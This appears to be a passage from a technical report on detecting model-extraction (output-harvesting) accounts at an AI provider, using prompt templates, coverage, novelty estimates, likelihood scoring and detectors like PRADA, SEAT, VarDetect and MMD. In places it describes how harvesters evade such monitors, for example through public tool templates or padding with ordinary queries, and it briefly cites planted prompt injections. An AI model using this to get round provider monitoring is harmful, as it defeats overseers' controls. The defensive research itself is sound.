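If two prompts share 50 fixed shingles and each has 5 others, their overlap is 0.83. If the slot in each prompt instead holds a different document with 200 shingles, the overlap falls to 0.11, and the search will probably miss the template.

The method works well when a template's slots are short. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) applied MinHash to about 2.5 million image prompts, with exact copies already removed, and found that 67% overlapped with another prompt by more than 0.8. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used a simpler comparison of shared words on 15,300 instructions that people planted in web pages to manipulate AI systems, and found that the instructions came from 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases.

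### Separating fixed words from changing ones

Engineers who analyse system logs have a similar problem, because software prints the same message over and over with different file names and numbers. He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing*, describe Drain, an algorithm that recovers the templates as the messages arrive. Suppose it receives these five prompts:

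1. Analyse the sales of shoes and explain each step
2. Analyse the sales of bread and explain each step
3. Analyse the costs of bread and explain each step
4. Analyse the sales of garden furniture and explain each step
5. Write a short birthday poem for my favourite aunt

Drain compares a prompt only with templates that have the same number of words and, usually, the same first word. It then calculates

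similarity = matching fixed words / fixed words in the template.

Prompt 1 has no existing template to match, so it becomes the first template. Eight of the nine words in prompt 2 match that template, which gives a similarity of 0.89. This is above the 0.5 threshold for a new template without digits, so Drain accepts the match and replaces "shoes" with a wildcard.

Drain becomes stricter as it finds more changing words. For a template that started without digits, the threshold after *k* replacements is the smaller of 1 and 0.5 + 0.5 log₂(*k* + 1), so one replacement raises it to 1. Prompt 3 matches only seven of the eight remaining fixed words, so it starts a new template. Prompts 4 and 5 also start new templates, because prompt 4 has ten words and prompt 5 begins with "Write".

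That leaves four templates where a person would see two. An optional step merges them by finding the longest series of words that two templates share in the same order and dividing its length by that of the shorter template. Suppose the provider merges at 0.75. Prompt 3 shares seven words with the first template, for a score of 7/9, or 0.78. Drain merges the two and keeps the shared words:

> Analyse the … of … and explain each step

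Prompt 4 contains all seven of these words and joins the template as well. The poem shares none of them and stays separate.

Drain grouped messages from 11 sets of system logs with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00, and He and colleagues needed the merging step for only one set. Prompts would probably need it much more often, because a slot can hold anything from one word to a whole contract. *SCOPE* (2026), a newer log parser that builds on Drain, matches templates from both ends. That might suit prompts, since *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) found that developers usually put the main input at the beginning or end.

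All these methods compare words, so they treat a reworded instruction as a new template. Embeddings can group the rewordings by meaning. An account with hundreds of rewordings of the same instruction would be unusual, because a product needs only one. A company testing which wording works best would have several, though probably not hundreds.

### Measuring reuse

Once the provider has the templates, it can calculate the following features. The last column gives the results for the five prompts, counting words instead of tokens.

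| Feature | Calculation | Five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-template share | Requests that use the commonest template / all requests | 4/5 = 80% |
| Fixed share | Fixed tokens / all prompt tokens | 28/46 = 61% |
| Variety of slot fills | Different fills / requests that use the template | 4/4 = 100% |
| Answers per prompt | All requests / different prompts | 5/5 = 1 |
| Accounts per template | Accounts that send the same fixed text | 1 |

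Fills can all differ and still be nearly the same, so a provider can also record what share of them have a near-copy. The provider could count two fills as near-copies if their ROUGE-L similarity is at least 0.7, the threshold *Self-Instruct* used to reject tasks.

Template reuse may not distinguish training-data generation from product use, because almost every product uses a template too. Wang and colleagues found that a perfect cache could have reused 54% of the processing for business API traffic on Alibaba's service. Fewer than one request in a thousand continued a conversation, and single-turn requests accounted for 97% of the reuse. The researchers attribute this to customers' programs sending the same system prompt every time.

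Templates are also common in public code. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 different prompts from programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 94% of the prompts that included material to work on, the program supplied that material at run time. Doing one task on changing inputs is thus the normal way to build software on a model. The collection leaves out companies' private code, but there is little reason to think private products use fewer templates.

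A high top-template share is therefore weak evidence of harvesting. Useful evidence has to come from the content of the slots and the task described in the fixed text.

### What fills the slots

Suppose A's system prompt has 400 tokens and shoppers' messages average 40. B puts 60 tokens of instructions in front of 90-token problems, and C has 300 tokens of each. C uses a second template for its spreadsheet questions. With some further invented figures, a week looks like this:

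| Feature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-template share | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Fixed share | 91% | 40% | 50% |
| Different inputs | 8,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| Requests per different input | 1.25 | 1.01 | 10 |
| Inputs with a near-copy | 70% | 2% | 2% |
| Accounts with the same fixed text | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A rule that flagged the account with the highest fixed share would pick A, the shop. A has more near-copies than the other two because many shoppers ask where their order is, while B's program filters out similar problems and C's engineers saw no point in testing the same thing twice.

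The number of requests per input separates B from C only because B wants one answer to each problem. If B collected ten answers to each of 1,000 problems, as *MetaMath* roughly did, its requests per input would match C's. The timing of the repeats might then help tell them apart, since B could request all ten answers at once, whereas C repeats a question only when the next test run starts. The novelty of the inputs could also help, because C will send the same ones again next week.

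C's second account may be the best evidence in its favour. A regression test checks a product, so the product should be sending the same fixed text with real customers' questions in the slots. If the provider finds that traffic, which B has no product to generate, C's explanation becomes much more believable. This check doesn't work for a company that tests one provider's model but runs its product on another's.

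A slot's contents are more informative than its type. Mao and colleagues studied 2,163 templates from open-source applications. About 51% had a slot for the main material, such as a document or code, and 43% had one for a short setting, such as a language or a user name. A quarter had a slot for a user's question, and a fifth had one for background such as the chat history. The data-analyst job's {industry} slot would count as a short setting, like the language menu in a translation app. A chat-history slot suggests a person is taking part, but Xiaomi's job, which replayed real users' conversations, would also have had one.

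A provider could also test whether a model wrote the text that fills a template's slots. Khilar had a small model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of WildChat users. A classifier distinguished the rewrites from real prompts with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98, and only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as written by users. A larger model might imitate people better. The test would also miss a data-generation job that took its questions from a human-written dataset, and it would wrongly flag products that pass one model's output to another.

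### Instructions that suit a training set

Some fixed instructions are especially useful for building a training set. The provider can see them in a single request, so they are a separate signal from repetition.

For example, a laboratory can use a rubric-grading prompt to score a student model's attempts, and a school can use the same kind of prompt to mark essays. Mao and colleagues found that "score" was a frequent output format in templates for finding information.

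Instructions to write out the reasoning are another example, though tutors and auditors need them too. In Mao and colleagues' sample, 27.5% of templates gave the model a series of steps to follow. Even if every harvesting job did so, finding such steps would multiply the odds of harvesting by at most 1/0.275, or 3.6. Odds of one in 1,000 would rise to at most one in 275. A request to show the reasoning could be a stronger marker, since many of those templates set out steps without making one. Anthropic attributed a still narrower instruction to DeepSeek, which was to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer.

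Training sets and products also both need a strict storage format, so that a program can file thousands of answers without human help. About 40% of the templates specified a format or style for the output. The most common format after ordinary text was JSON, which puts information into labelled fields. Of the templates using JSON, 44% named and described every field.

When Mao and colleagues asked an open Llama 3 model for JSON, only 40% of its answers contained just JSON. Adding an instruction to leave out all other text raised this to 100%. Engineers whose programs crash on extra text will soon add that instruction, whether they are generating training data or running a product.

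The choice of fields in a template may be better evidence of its purpose than how strict the template is. A dataset builder might request a difficulty rating and a skill label with each problem and worked solution, to balance the collection later. A shop's AI assistant has no use for a difficulty rating, but a publisher of school exercises does, so that field alone doesn't rule out product use.

An innocent account can still show all of these markers together. An exam-marking service would use a rubric, ask for the reasons behind each mark and store the result in fixed fields. C's company might do the same if it had a model grade the answers in its regression test.

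### Templates in a public chat log

WildChat is one of the few logs that show actual templates, because it includes the text of conversations. Its organisers gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) counted a 500-character opening as a template if at least 100 conversations shared it. The 774 templates they found accounted for 39% of the log's largest version.

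The most common template, with about 200,000 conversations, was for having the model play a character in a game's group chat. Others in the top ten were for checking job advertisements, tidying lists of ingredients or translating recipes, and look like parts of products. Two were fairly clearly for training data. One described the model as "generating synthetic data" showing different styles of thinking, and the other, in Vietnamese, was for producing question-and-answer pairs with step-by-step explanations. Together they account for about 65,000 of the top ten's 535,000 conversations, or 12%. Most of the heaviest template use on this free service, which attracted plenty of scripts, therefore appears to have had some other purpose.

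The template count is probably too low. The 500-character rule would miss the data-analyst job entirely, because the second slot in its template, a situation that changes from prompt to prompt, comes well before the 500th character.

Nearly all of the top ten appeared in surges after September 2024, a period Hicke and Tomlinson left out of their main analysis. Khilar's final test used weeks that ended on 1 September 2024, so it also excluded the surges. A commercial API carries much more scripted traffic than those weeks did, so Khilar's false-alarm rates may be lower than a provider would see if its honest customers mostly send templates.

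### The same template in unrelated accounts

A template used within one account shows only that a program wrote the requests. A template is more informative when accounts with no known connection send the same 60-word paragraph, because separate authors would hardly ever write it by chance. Either one organisation controls the accounts, as with Alibaba's fixed prompt, or their owners copied the text from the same place.

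Copying of prompts seems to be rare in business traffic. Wang and colleagues found very little cache reuse between different users on Alibaba's service and concluded that customers tend to write their own system prompts. But a cache compares prompts from the first token, so it would miss a copied prompt if each company put its own name in the first line.

Copying is more common in public code. Basmov and colleagues had 85,209 prompts before removing duplicates, including 8,169 groups of identical ones. Most groups were pairs, but one prompt appeared 580 times. It is an instruction to answer in detail from a supplied text and to admit when the answer is not there, which a tutorial on searching documents might include. If half of those copies ran under separate accounts, a provider would see about 290 unrelated customers using the same template, a number comparable to the "hundreds" of accounts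 in Moonshot's campaign.

*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 prompts from 92 public collections and found 260 that appeared in more than one collection. People browse such collections for prompts to reuse. Popular open-source tools spread templates even faster, because everyone who installs the tool sends its built-in prompt. A software vendor can spread a template the same way if each customer enters their own API key. WildChat's second most common template, for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, was the only one in the top ten that did not arrive in a surge. It was probably a popular prompt that many people pasted in.

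A provider that finds a shared template can first search for it in public code and websites. If the template is public, its reuse is weak evidence that the accounts are connected. A template that exists nowhere in public and appears in 300 new accounts on the same day is much stronger evidence of coordination, although a vendor launching a private product could also cause it. The text that fills the template's slots may distinguish the two cases. The vendor's customers would ask about their own businesses, and some of their questions would coincide, whereas a campaign's accounts might divide up a single list with hardly any overlap.

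It is unclear how much a shared template adds to other signals. Khilar's detector of unusual shared interests caught mathematics campaigns in 79% of weeks without a fixed template and in 94% with one. But repeated runs without a template ranged from 79% to 93%, so the difference may be due to chance.

A harvester can also run its job through a public tool such as OpenHands, so that its prompts share a template with those of innocent users. A provider that ignores known public templates would then have only the text filled into the template's slots as evidence.

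## Coverage of a capability space

Even when a harvester takes its fixed text from a public tool, it may fill the slots according to a plan. Data-generation jobs often cover a list of skills evenly, whereas a product's users keep returning to a few. Coverage measures how many cells of a capability space an account's requests fall into, and how evenly they are spread.

The idea comes from research on small classifiers, where it was possible to calculate how much of a model a customer had explored.

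### Coverage of a classifier's inputs

*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor for decision trees that companies rent out through an API. A decision tree sorts an input by a series of questions, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than $40,000, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A competitor who sends enough inputs can rebuild the tree from the answers. The monitor has two ways to estimate how close a customer is to being able to do this.

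One method measures what the customer could have learned. The monitor trains its own tree on the customer's queries and answers, then runs it on a set of examples from the model's owner. It calculates

information gain = *H*(*S*) − Σ (|*S*ₗ| / |*S*|) *H*(*S*ₗ),

where *S* is the set of examples, *S*ₗ is the part that ends up in leaf *l*, and *H* is the entropy of the true classes. The customer's "extraction status" is this gain as a percentage of the gain from the owner's tree. Suppose the examples are 50 applicants who repaid their loans and 50 who did not, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If the monitor's tree sorts them into two leaves of 50 that are each 90% correct, each leaf has an entropy of 0.47 and the gain is 0.53. If the owner's tree separates the two classes perfectly, the customer's status is 53%.

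The other method measures how much of the input space the customer has covered. For each leaf, the monitor stores the smallest and largest value the customer has tried for each feature, and these form a box. If a leaf covers incomes from $0 to $40,000 and ages from 20 to 70, and the customer has tried incomes from $10,000 to $30,000 and ages from 30 to 55, the box fills a quarter of the leaf. The monitor adds up the boxes for each class and weights the classes by how common they are. This takes little memory, but two queries in opposite corners would count as covering the whole leaf. It also works only for numerical features, because there is no distance between "married" and "single".

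Kesarwani and colleagues tested both methods on trees built from tax, survey and email data. In one test, a single attacker had an extraction status of 28% after 1,000 queries. Three attackers who sent 1,000 each and pooled the answers reached 51%, and five reached 69%. The coverage measure followed the attackers' real progress more closely than information gain, which overestimated that progress early in one type of attack.

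The experiments simulated only attackers, so they don't show how much of the space an honest customer would cover. A bank that ran every applicant through a rented loan model might eventually cover most of it too.

### A map for a language model

A decision tree has a fixed list of features, and every input in a leaf gets the same answer, so the monitor has a full description of the space and how it divides. A language model accepts any text, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Ten billion requests would cover 10⁻⁹⁰ of them, so by this measure every customer's coverage is practically zero.

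The provider therefore needs a map with a manageable number of cells. The cells can be named categories or clusters of embeddings, as with topics. A taxonomy of skills, such as solving simultaneous equations or finding the error in a database query, can separate requests that share a subject but need different skills. For example, it can separate translating a tax letter from calculating the tax due, while clusters may put both requests in the same cell because the subject is the same.

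*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) measured coverage with embeddings to protect image encoders, which are models that turn pictures into embeddings. It used random projections to divide the embedding space into 4,096 cells. In the usual version of this method, the program picks 12 random directions and records which side of each an embedding falls on. This gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations, and similar pictures tend to share one.

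Customers with an ordinary picture-sorting task filled less than 30% of the cells after 50,000 queries. Someone copying the encoder with ImageNet, a large and varied picture collection, filled about 80% after around 100,000. The difference in query volume probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because each dataset's share levelled off as queries accumulated. The system added more noise to a customer's results as coverage grew. With 100,000 ImageNet queries, the noise reduced a stolen encoder's accuracy on one sorting task from 68% to 12%, while an honest customer's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

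The number of cells was important. If there are too many, nearly every query lands in its own cell, and coverage becomes another count of queries. Even a simple task fills most of the map if there are too few.

A language model provider could not simply apply this rule, which treats high coverage as suspicious. The honest customers in these experiments each had one task, but a general chatbot's users ask about almost everything. A harvester may also want only one valuable capability, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out. The rule would flag the chatbot and miss account B, which collects mathematics problems.

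### Share, evenness and order

If a map has *K* cells and an account has visited *V* of them, the share visited is *V*/*K*. Evenness can use the effective number of topics from earlier:

evenness = exp(*H*) / *V*.

It equals 1 if the account sent the same number of requests to every cell it visited, and approaches 1/*V* if nearly all the requests went to one cell.

With the small cells used earlier for topic concentration, A visits 20, B visits 50 for mathematics and one for physics, and C visits 20 for sales analysis and one for spreadsheets. If the whole map has 1,000 cells, the results are:

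| Measure | A (shop assistant) | B (training data) | C (regression test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of map visited | 2.0% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Evenness | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All three accounts cover little of the map, so the share covered within an account's main subject is more informative. If the map has 60 cells for mathematics, B has covered 83% of them. C may cover as large a share of the sales analysis cells, since engineers want a test to include features that users rarely use. For the same reason, evenness distinguishes B from A but not from C.

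The contrast with a real product could be greater. In many collections, the most popular item comes up about twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. A product whose requests followed that pattern over 500 cells would have an effective number of 115. After 10,000 requests, they would have covered nearly all the cells, so the product's evenness would be about 0.23.

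A provider doesn't know the harvester's list of skills, so the provider's cells won't match it exactly, but this may not matter much. The data-analyst job described earlier sent 20 requests for each of 1,000 pairs of industry and analysis. If those pairs fell at random into 500 of the provider's cells, its requests would cover about 432 of them with an evenness of 0.87, still far above the lopsided product's 0.23.

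But a dataset doesn't have to cover a capability space evenly. A job that takes its questions from a public collection will have the same gaps and overrepresented topics as that collection. The *OpenThoughts* results also suggest that a harvester may have little reason to aim for a wide mixture.

A strict quota would leave a more unusual pattern, with exactly 190 of B's 9,500 mathematics problems in each cell. If the program instead drew each problem's cell at random, the counts would typically differ from 190 by about 14. Independent users would almost never produce equal counts by chance.

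Khilar looked for campaigns that covered the space more evenly than independent draws would, but none of the real extraction strategies in the study did. In experiments on an image classifier, every strategy that actively chose its queries concentrated them, including one meant to pick inputs far from those it already had. However, the text campaigns were samples from finished datasets, and sampling would make any quota the datasets' builders had used harder to detect. A live job that filled a quota might still show this extra evenness.

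The order of visits can also reveal a list. If the data-analyst job finishes one pair before starting the next, 95% of its requests fall in the same cell as the previous request, compared with about 0.1% if it shuffles the list. However, a person who asks several questions about one problem also stays in the same cell.

Khilar tried to filter accounts by how predictable their sequence of topics was, but the filter discarded every harvesting account because a campaign on a few topics was more predictable than a human user. A second version, which kept accounts that were either unusually predictable or unusually unpredictable, retained 13% of the harvesting accounts and all the innocent accounts that were running evaluations. Order may be more useful for clearing C, which repeats its questions in much the same sequence at every test run.

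The provider can also track how quickly an account reaches new cells. A program that takes one problem from each mathematics cell in turn visits all 50 in 50 requests. Choosing cells uniformly at random would take 225 requests on average. Users with favourite subjects would take longer, and a large product might keep receiving rare requests for months.

### The chance that the next input is new

Cells show whether an account reaches new skills, and a related measure shows whether it sends new inputs. This measure uses an estimate that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed as part of the effort to break the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011). Biologists now use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains.

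If an account has sent *N* inputs, and *N*₁ of them appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next input is new ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

An input seen only once was new when it arrived. If most inputs so far have appeared only once, the next one will probably be new too.

Suppose that 7,500 of A's 8,000 different inputs appeared once and the other 500 appeared five times each. B retried 100 of its 9,900 inputs, so 9,800 appeared once. C sent every question ten times. The estimates are:

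| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs seen exactly once | 7,500 | 9,800 | 0 |
| Chance that the next is new | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Same, counting near-copies as repeats | At most 0.24 | About 0.96 | 0 |

The last row separates the accounts best. Most of A's new inputs are rewordings of old questions, since 70% have a near-copy. Only the remaining 2,400 can count as seen once, or 0.24 of all requests. B's program filters out near-copies, so its estimate hardly changes. By this measure, B keeps sending new inputs, A mostly repeats earlier questions, and C sends nothing new.

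As with requests per input, the difference from C would disappear if B collected several answers to each prompt. Two would be enough, because no prompt would then appear just once. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes a query budget (total calls) from a data budget (distinct prompts), and the estimate works only against a harvester whose two budgets are close.

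To avoid this, the provider could count each distinct prompt once a day and calculate the share that the account had not sent on any earlier day. B's share would return to nearly 1 if B collected all its answers to a problem on the same day, while C's would stay at 0 after its first day. But a job that ran through its whole list once a day for ten days would also have a share of 0 after the first day, so this measure would not distinguish it from C.

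The estimate also assumes that inputs are independent draws from an unchanging source. With 10,000 such draws, a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that the true chance of something new exceeds its average by three percentage points in at most about one in 8,000 cases. A program working through a list breaks this assumption. At the end of C's first test run, all 1,000 questions have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 1. The next request repeats the first question, so the true chance of something new is 0.

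### Narrow overall, evenly spread within

B looked narrow with large topic cells and varied with small ones. Other data-generation jobs aimed at one skill should show the same pattern if they avoid near-duplicate requests. Requests from a group of students with the same homework would look narrow at both scales.

Khilar turned this expectation into a two-scale score for groups of accounts:

score = log *S*(wide) − log *S*(narrow).

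*S* measures how concentrated a group's requests are in the embedding space, compared with independent ordinary requests, for which *S* is 1. The bandwidth sets how far apart two texts can be and still count as close. Texts on the same broad subject count as close at the wide setting (4), but only near-copies and prompts from the same template do at the narrow setting (0.5).

Suppose a group collecting varied mathematics problems has a concentration of 60 at the wide bandwidth and 2 at the narrow one. Using natural logarithms, its score is log 60 − log 2, or 3.4. A homework group might have concentrations of 60 and 20, for a score of 1.1. A group with an ordinary mix of requests would have a concentration of about 1 at both bandwidths, for a score of 0. But the innocent groups that Khilar's detector picked out usually scored above 0. In populations of 250 accounts, their median score was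 about 1.3, and 1% of them scored above 3.3.

If the provider scored single accounts the same way, B should score highest, because its requests share a subject but are rarely near-copies. A and C would score lower because A's near-copies and C's exact repeats would raise concentration at the narrow bandwidth.

The score caught many simulated campaigns, but apparently not for the expected reason. Khilar found that it caught campaigns made of GSM8K questions, which are school mathematics problems written by people, in 94% of weeks, and campaigns made of *MetaMath*'s generated problems in 79%. If the score detected generated data, it should have caught the human-written questions less often.

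The difference between those two figures may be chance, as in the fixed-template test described earlier. And a carefully edited set of human-written questions probably has few near-copies too, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out that the score responds to an even spread. Khilar tested that more directly by changing how similar a campaign's prompts were to one another:

| Change to the campaign | Expected effect | Weeks caught before | After |
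|---|---|---|---|
| Include four rephrasings of each generated problem | Large fall | 88% | 80% |
| Send exact repeats of generated problems | Large fall | 79% | 73% |
| Choose real users' prompts that are far apart | Rise | 1% | 4% |

The rephrasing test was weaker than it looks because most of the rephrasings were too far apart to count as near-copies. Exact repeats don't have that problem, and they also had little effect. Spreading out real users' prompts did not make them detectable.

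In another test, Khilar used six bandwidths and compared each suspicious group with innocent groups that were equally concentrated at the widest bandwidth, so any difference had to come from finer detail. The test caught none of the campaigns that had been padded with ordinary prompts.

Khilar wrote down predictions before the rephrasing and repetition tests, and dropped the original interpretation when those predictions failed. The results fit a simpler interpretation, that the score rises when a group of accounts shares a subject that ordinary traffic rarely covers. Benchmark runs by innocent customers can therefore raise it too. The narrow bandwidth is still useful because dividing one concentration by the other cancels much of the week-to-week drift in traffic. But a high score is not good evidence that a program wrote the prompts or removed the near-copies.

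### Coverage tests on language-model queries

Liu and colleagues tested a coverage score more directly, as one of the methods they compared with their own. They took the score from CAP, a defence that alters a model's answers as a customer's coverage grows, and used it only to raise alarms. In 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal ones, it detected 21.4% of the extraction cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9%.

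They also adapted the score to windows of 1,500 queries and set its limits from normal traffic. When they flagged only windows that differed from normal in the direction CAP's designers expected, they caught 28.6% of the windows made up entirely of extraction queries. Flagging differences in either direction caught all of them but raised the false-alarm rate from 6.6% to 12.6%.

The 28.6% matches four pairings out of 14, which suggests that the one-directional rule worked perfectly in four and failed completely in the other ten. Whether harvesting looks broad or narrow depends on what the provider compares it with. Extraction queries drawn from an encyclopedia may look broad next to film reviews but narrow next to general chatbot traffic. A provider that flagged only high coverage, or only low coverage, could miss most campaigns.

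The windows in this experiment were samples from research datasets, and much of the normal traffic came from a single task, such as judging film reviews. Khilar's accounts came from consumer chat. No public study appears to have measured coverage, evenness or novelty on commercial API accounts whose purpose was known, so nobody outside the providers can say how often a real test suite looks like B or a real harvester looks like A.

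A provider could find out by comparing the accounts it has banned for harvesting with accounts that run test suites or chatbots, or that are authorised to generate training data. But the banned accounts would be a skewed sample. If the provider had found them through their shared templates, for example, it would learn little from them about harvesters who vary their wording.

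## Turning the features into a score for one account

No feature so far separates every harvester from every product. Account B, which generates mathematics training data, matched C's regression test on timing and topic concentration, and differed mainly in how many of its inputs were new. A provider can combine several features into one score and flag the accounts whose score exceeds a threshold.

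The provider can set the weights and the threshold by training a classifier on accounts it knows to be harvesting. It can instead use only ordinary traffic and flag any account that differs too much from that traffic.

### What each approach needs

To train a classifier, the provider calculates the features for accounts it has banned for harvesting and for accounts that it knows run products. A program then finds the weights that best separate the two groups.

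The known harvesters are the weak point. There may be only a few dozen, and they are a skewed sample, so the weights will suit the kinds of harvester the provider has already caught. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) calls it unrealistic to assume that a defender has the attacker's data. A classifier can also learn a difference that holds on average but not among the most extreme innocent accounts, as happened with Khilar's classifier for dataset prompts.

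A test calibrated on ordinary traffic doesn't need examples of known harvesters, so it can catch a method that nobody has seen before. It does need a large, recent sample of that traffic that contains little harvesting. The test measures only how unusual an account is, so a customer with an unusual but honest product will score high, and a harvester who sends ordinary-looking requests will score low. The threshold also becomes inaccurate when ordinary traffic changes.

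### Adding up weak evidence

If the provider has known cases, it can score each feature by how much more common it is among harvesters than among production accounts:

score = Σ ln (share of harvesters with the feature / share of production accounts with it).

Each fraction is a likelihood ratio, like the *r* defined earlier for a single request. If an account lacks a feature, the provider uses the shares of accounts that lack it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

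Suppose the provider has measured four yes-or-no features, with these invented results:

| Feature | Harvesters | Production accounts | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics below 2 | 60% | 30% | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Under 10% of inputs have a near-copy | 80% | 20% | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Chance that the next input is new above 0.9 | 70% | 10% | +1.9 | −1.1 |
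| Fewer than 6 effective hours a day | 50% | 25% | +0.7 | −0.4 |

Account A, the shop assistant, has none of the four features and scores −3.5. B has all four and scores 4.7. C has all except new inputs and scores 1.7. None of these features has a ratio above 7, but B's four ratios multiply to 2 × 4 × 7 × 2 = 112, and C's multiply to about 5. The probability that an account with B's score is harvesting also depends on how rare harvesters are.

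The shares are estimates, and a small sample makes them imprecise. If the 60% in the first row came from 20 known harvesters, its standard error would be 11 percentage points, and the true ratio could easily be 1.6 or 2.4 instead of 2. If none of the 20 had some feature, the ratio would be 0 and its logarithm minus infinity, so that feature alone would clear any account that had it. A common fix is to add one imaginary case with the feature and one without, which turns 0 out of 20 into 1 out of 22.

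### Features that overlap

Adding the scores is correct only if the features are independent within each group. Two of these four probably aren't, because near-copies count as repeats, so an account that keeps sending new inputs must have few of them.

Suppose every account with the third feature also has the second. The two then give three possible results, and the provider should score them together:

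| Near-copies and new inputs | Harvesters | Production accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few near-copies, mostly new inputs | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Few near-copies, not mostly new inputs | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Many near-copies | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

B's ratio for this pair is 7. Scoring the features separately gave it 4 × 7 = 28, which counted some of the same evidence twice. The corrected totals are:

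| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with features added separately | −3.5 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Score with the overlap counted once | −2.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Production accounts with the same combination | 42% | 0.75% | 0.75% |

A provider without known harvesters could calculate only the last row. B and C are equally rare among production accounts, so a test based on rarity would treat them alike. They differ in the harvesters' column, where B's combination is seven times as common as C's.

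Timing features overlap even more. A scheduled job will have few active hours, a high peak, and a high coefficient of variation over the week, so adding all three would count the same schedule three times.

A provider can't make a joint table of all the features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a few dozen known harvesters would leave nearly all of them empty. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, instead finds one weight per feature while taking the others into account. If a feature appears twice, the regression splits the weight between the copies instead of counting the evidence twice. It still can't learn how features overlap among kinds of harvester missing from the examples.

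### Detectors for image classifiers

Like the decision-tree monitor described earlier, several detectors for image classifiers score a customer's queries together. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that looks at the distances between one client's queries. When a new image arrives, PRADA does the following:

1. It notes the class that the model gives the image, such as the digit 7.
2. It measures the distance from the new image to the nearest earlier image in the same class, pixel by pixel. To save memory, it drops many of the images that lie very close to earlier ones.
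3. Once it has more than 100 such distances, it removes extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

The test uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*₍₁₎ is the smallest distance, *x*₍₂₎ the next smallest and so on, *x̄* is the average, and the constants *a*ᵢ reflect the spacing that a bell curve would produce. *W* is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. The attacks in the study made new images by changing old ones by a fixed amount, so many distances were nearly equal and *W* fell.

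On a model for handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560. On a model for traffic signs, a threshold that produced no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four but triggered many false alarms on photographs taken from a car approaching a sign, because consecutive photographs were similar. The researchers also estimated that an attacker could avoid detection by adding three to ten dummy queries for every useful one.

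PRADA depends on the attacker making artificial images. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA quite insensitive to natural photographs from a different collection, even when they made up 30% of the queries. It may have the same weakness with language models, because someone collecting a model's outputs has plenty of natural text to send.

SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) uses an image encoder to look for pairs of similar queries within an account. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the encoder learns through adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs. To reproduce SEAT, *FDINet* (2023) started from the protected image classifier and trained it further. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT originally flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 sets of image queries, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times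 as many accounts.

Pal and colleagues built VarDetect, which compares a user's last 100 or so queries with the model's training data. It first trains a network to place training images and noisy copies of them in separate regions, so the noisy copies serve as examples of unusual input and no attacker's data is needed. The researchers tested it on models that recognise clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. An attacker who sent unrelated photographs could copy the traffic-sign model with 94% accuracy, but with only 7% if VarDetect cut off access at the first alarm.

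VarDetect was less effective when attackers mixed ordinary images into their queries. On the clothing model, it missed attackers whose harvesting queries made up 5% of their traffic but caught them at 15%. At the threshold used in these tests, it also flagged innocent users of the clothing and traffic-sign models who sent similar kinds of images that were not in the training data. It did not flag these users when the threshold was higher.

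These methods did not transfer well to text. When Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original procedure and SEAT to language-model queries, both did about as well as flagging users at random. PRADA flagged 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of innocent users and 15.0% of attackers.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

Liu and colleagues' own detector uses the same statistic as VarDetect, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), but applies it to ordinary text embeddings. If the window contains *m* requests with embeddings *x*, and a sample of the benign reference contains *n* requests with embeddings *y*, then

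MMD² = Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) / (*m*(*m* − 1)) + Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / (*n*(*n* − 1)) − 2 Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) / (*mn*).

Here *k* measures how similar two requests are. It equals exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²), where *d* is the distance between their embeddings and *h* sets how quickly *k* falls as *d* grows. *k* is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The detector averages the results for four values of *h* so that it responds both to near-copies and to requests that share only a broad subject.

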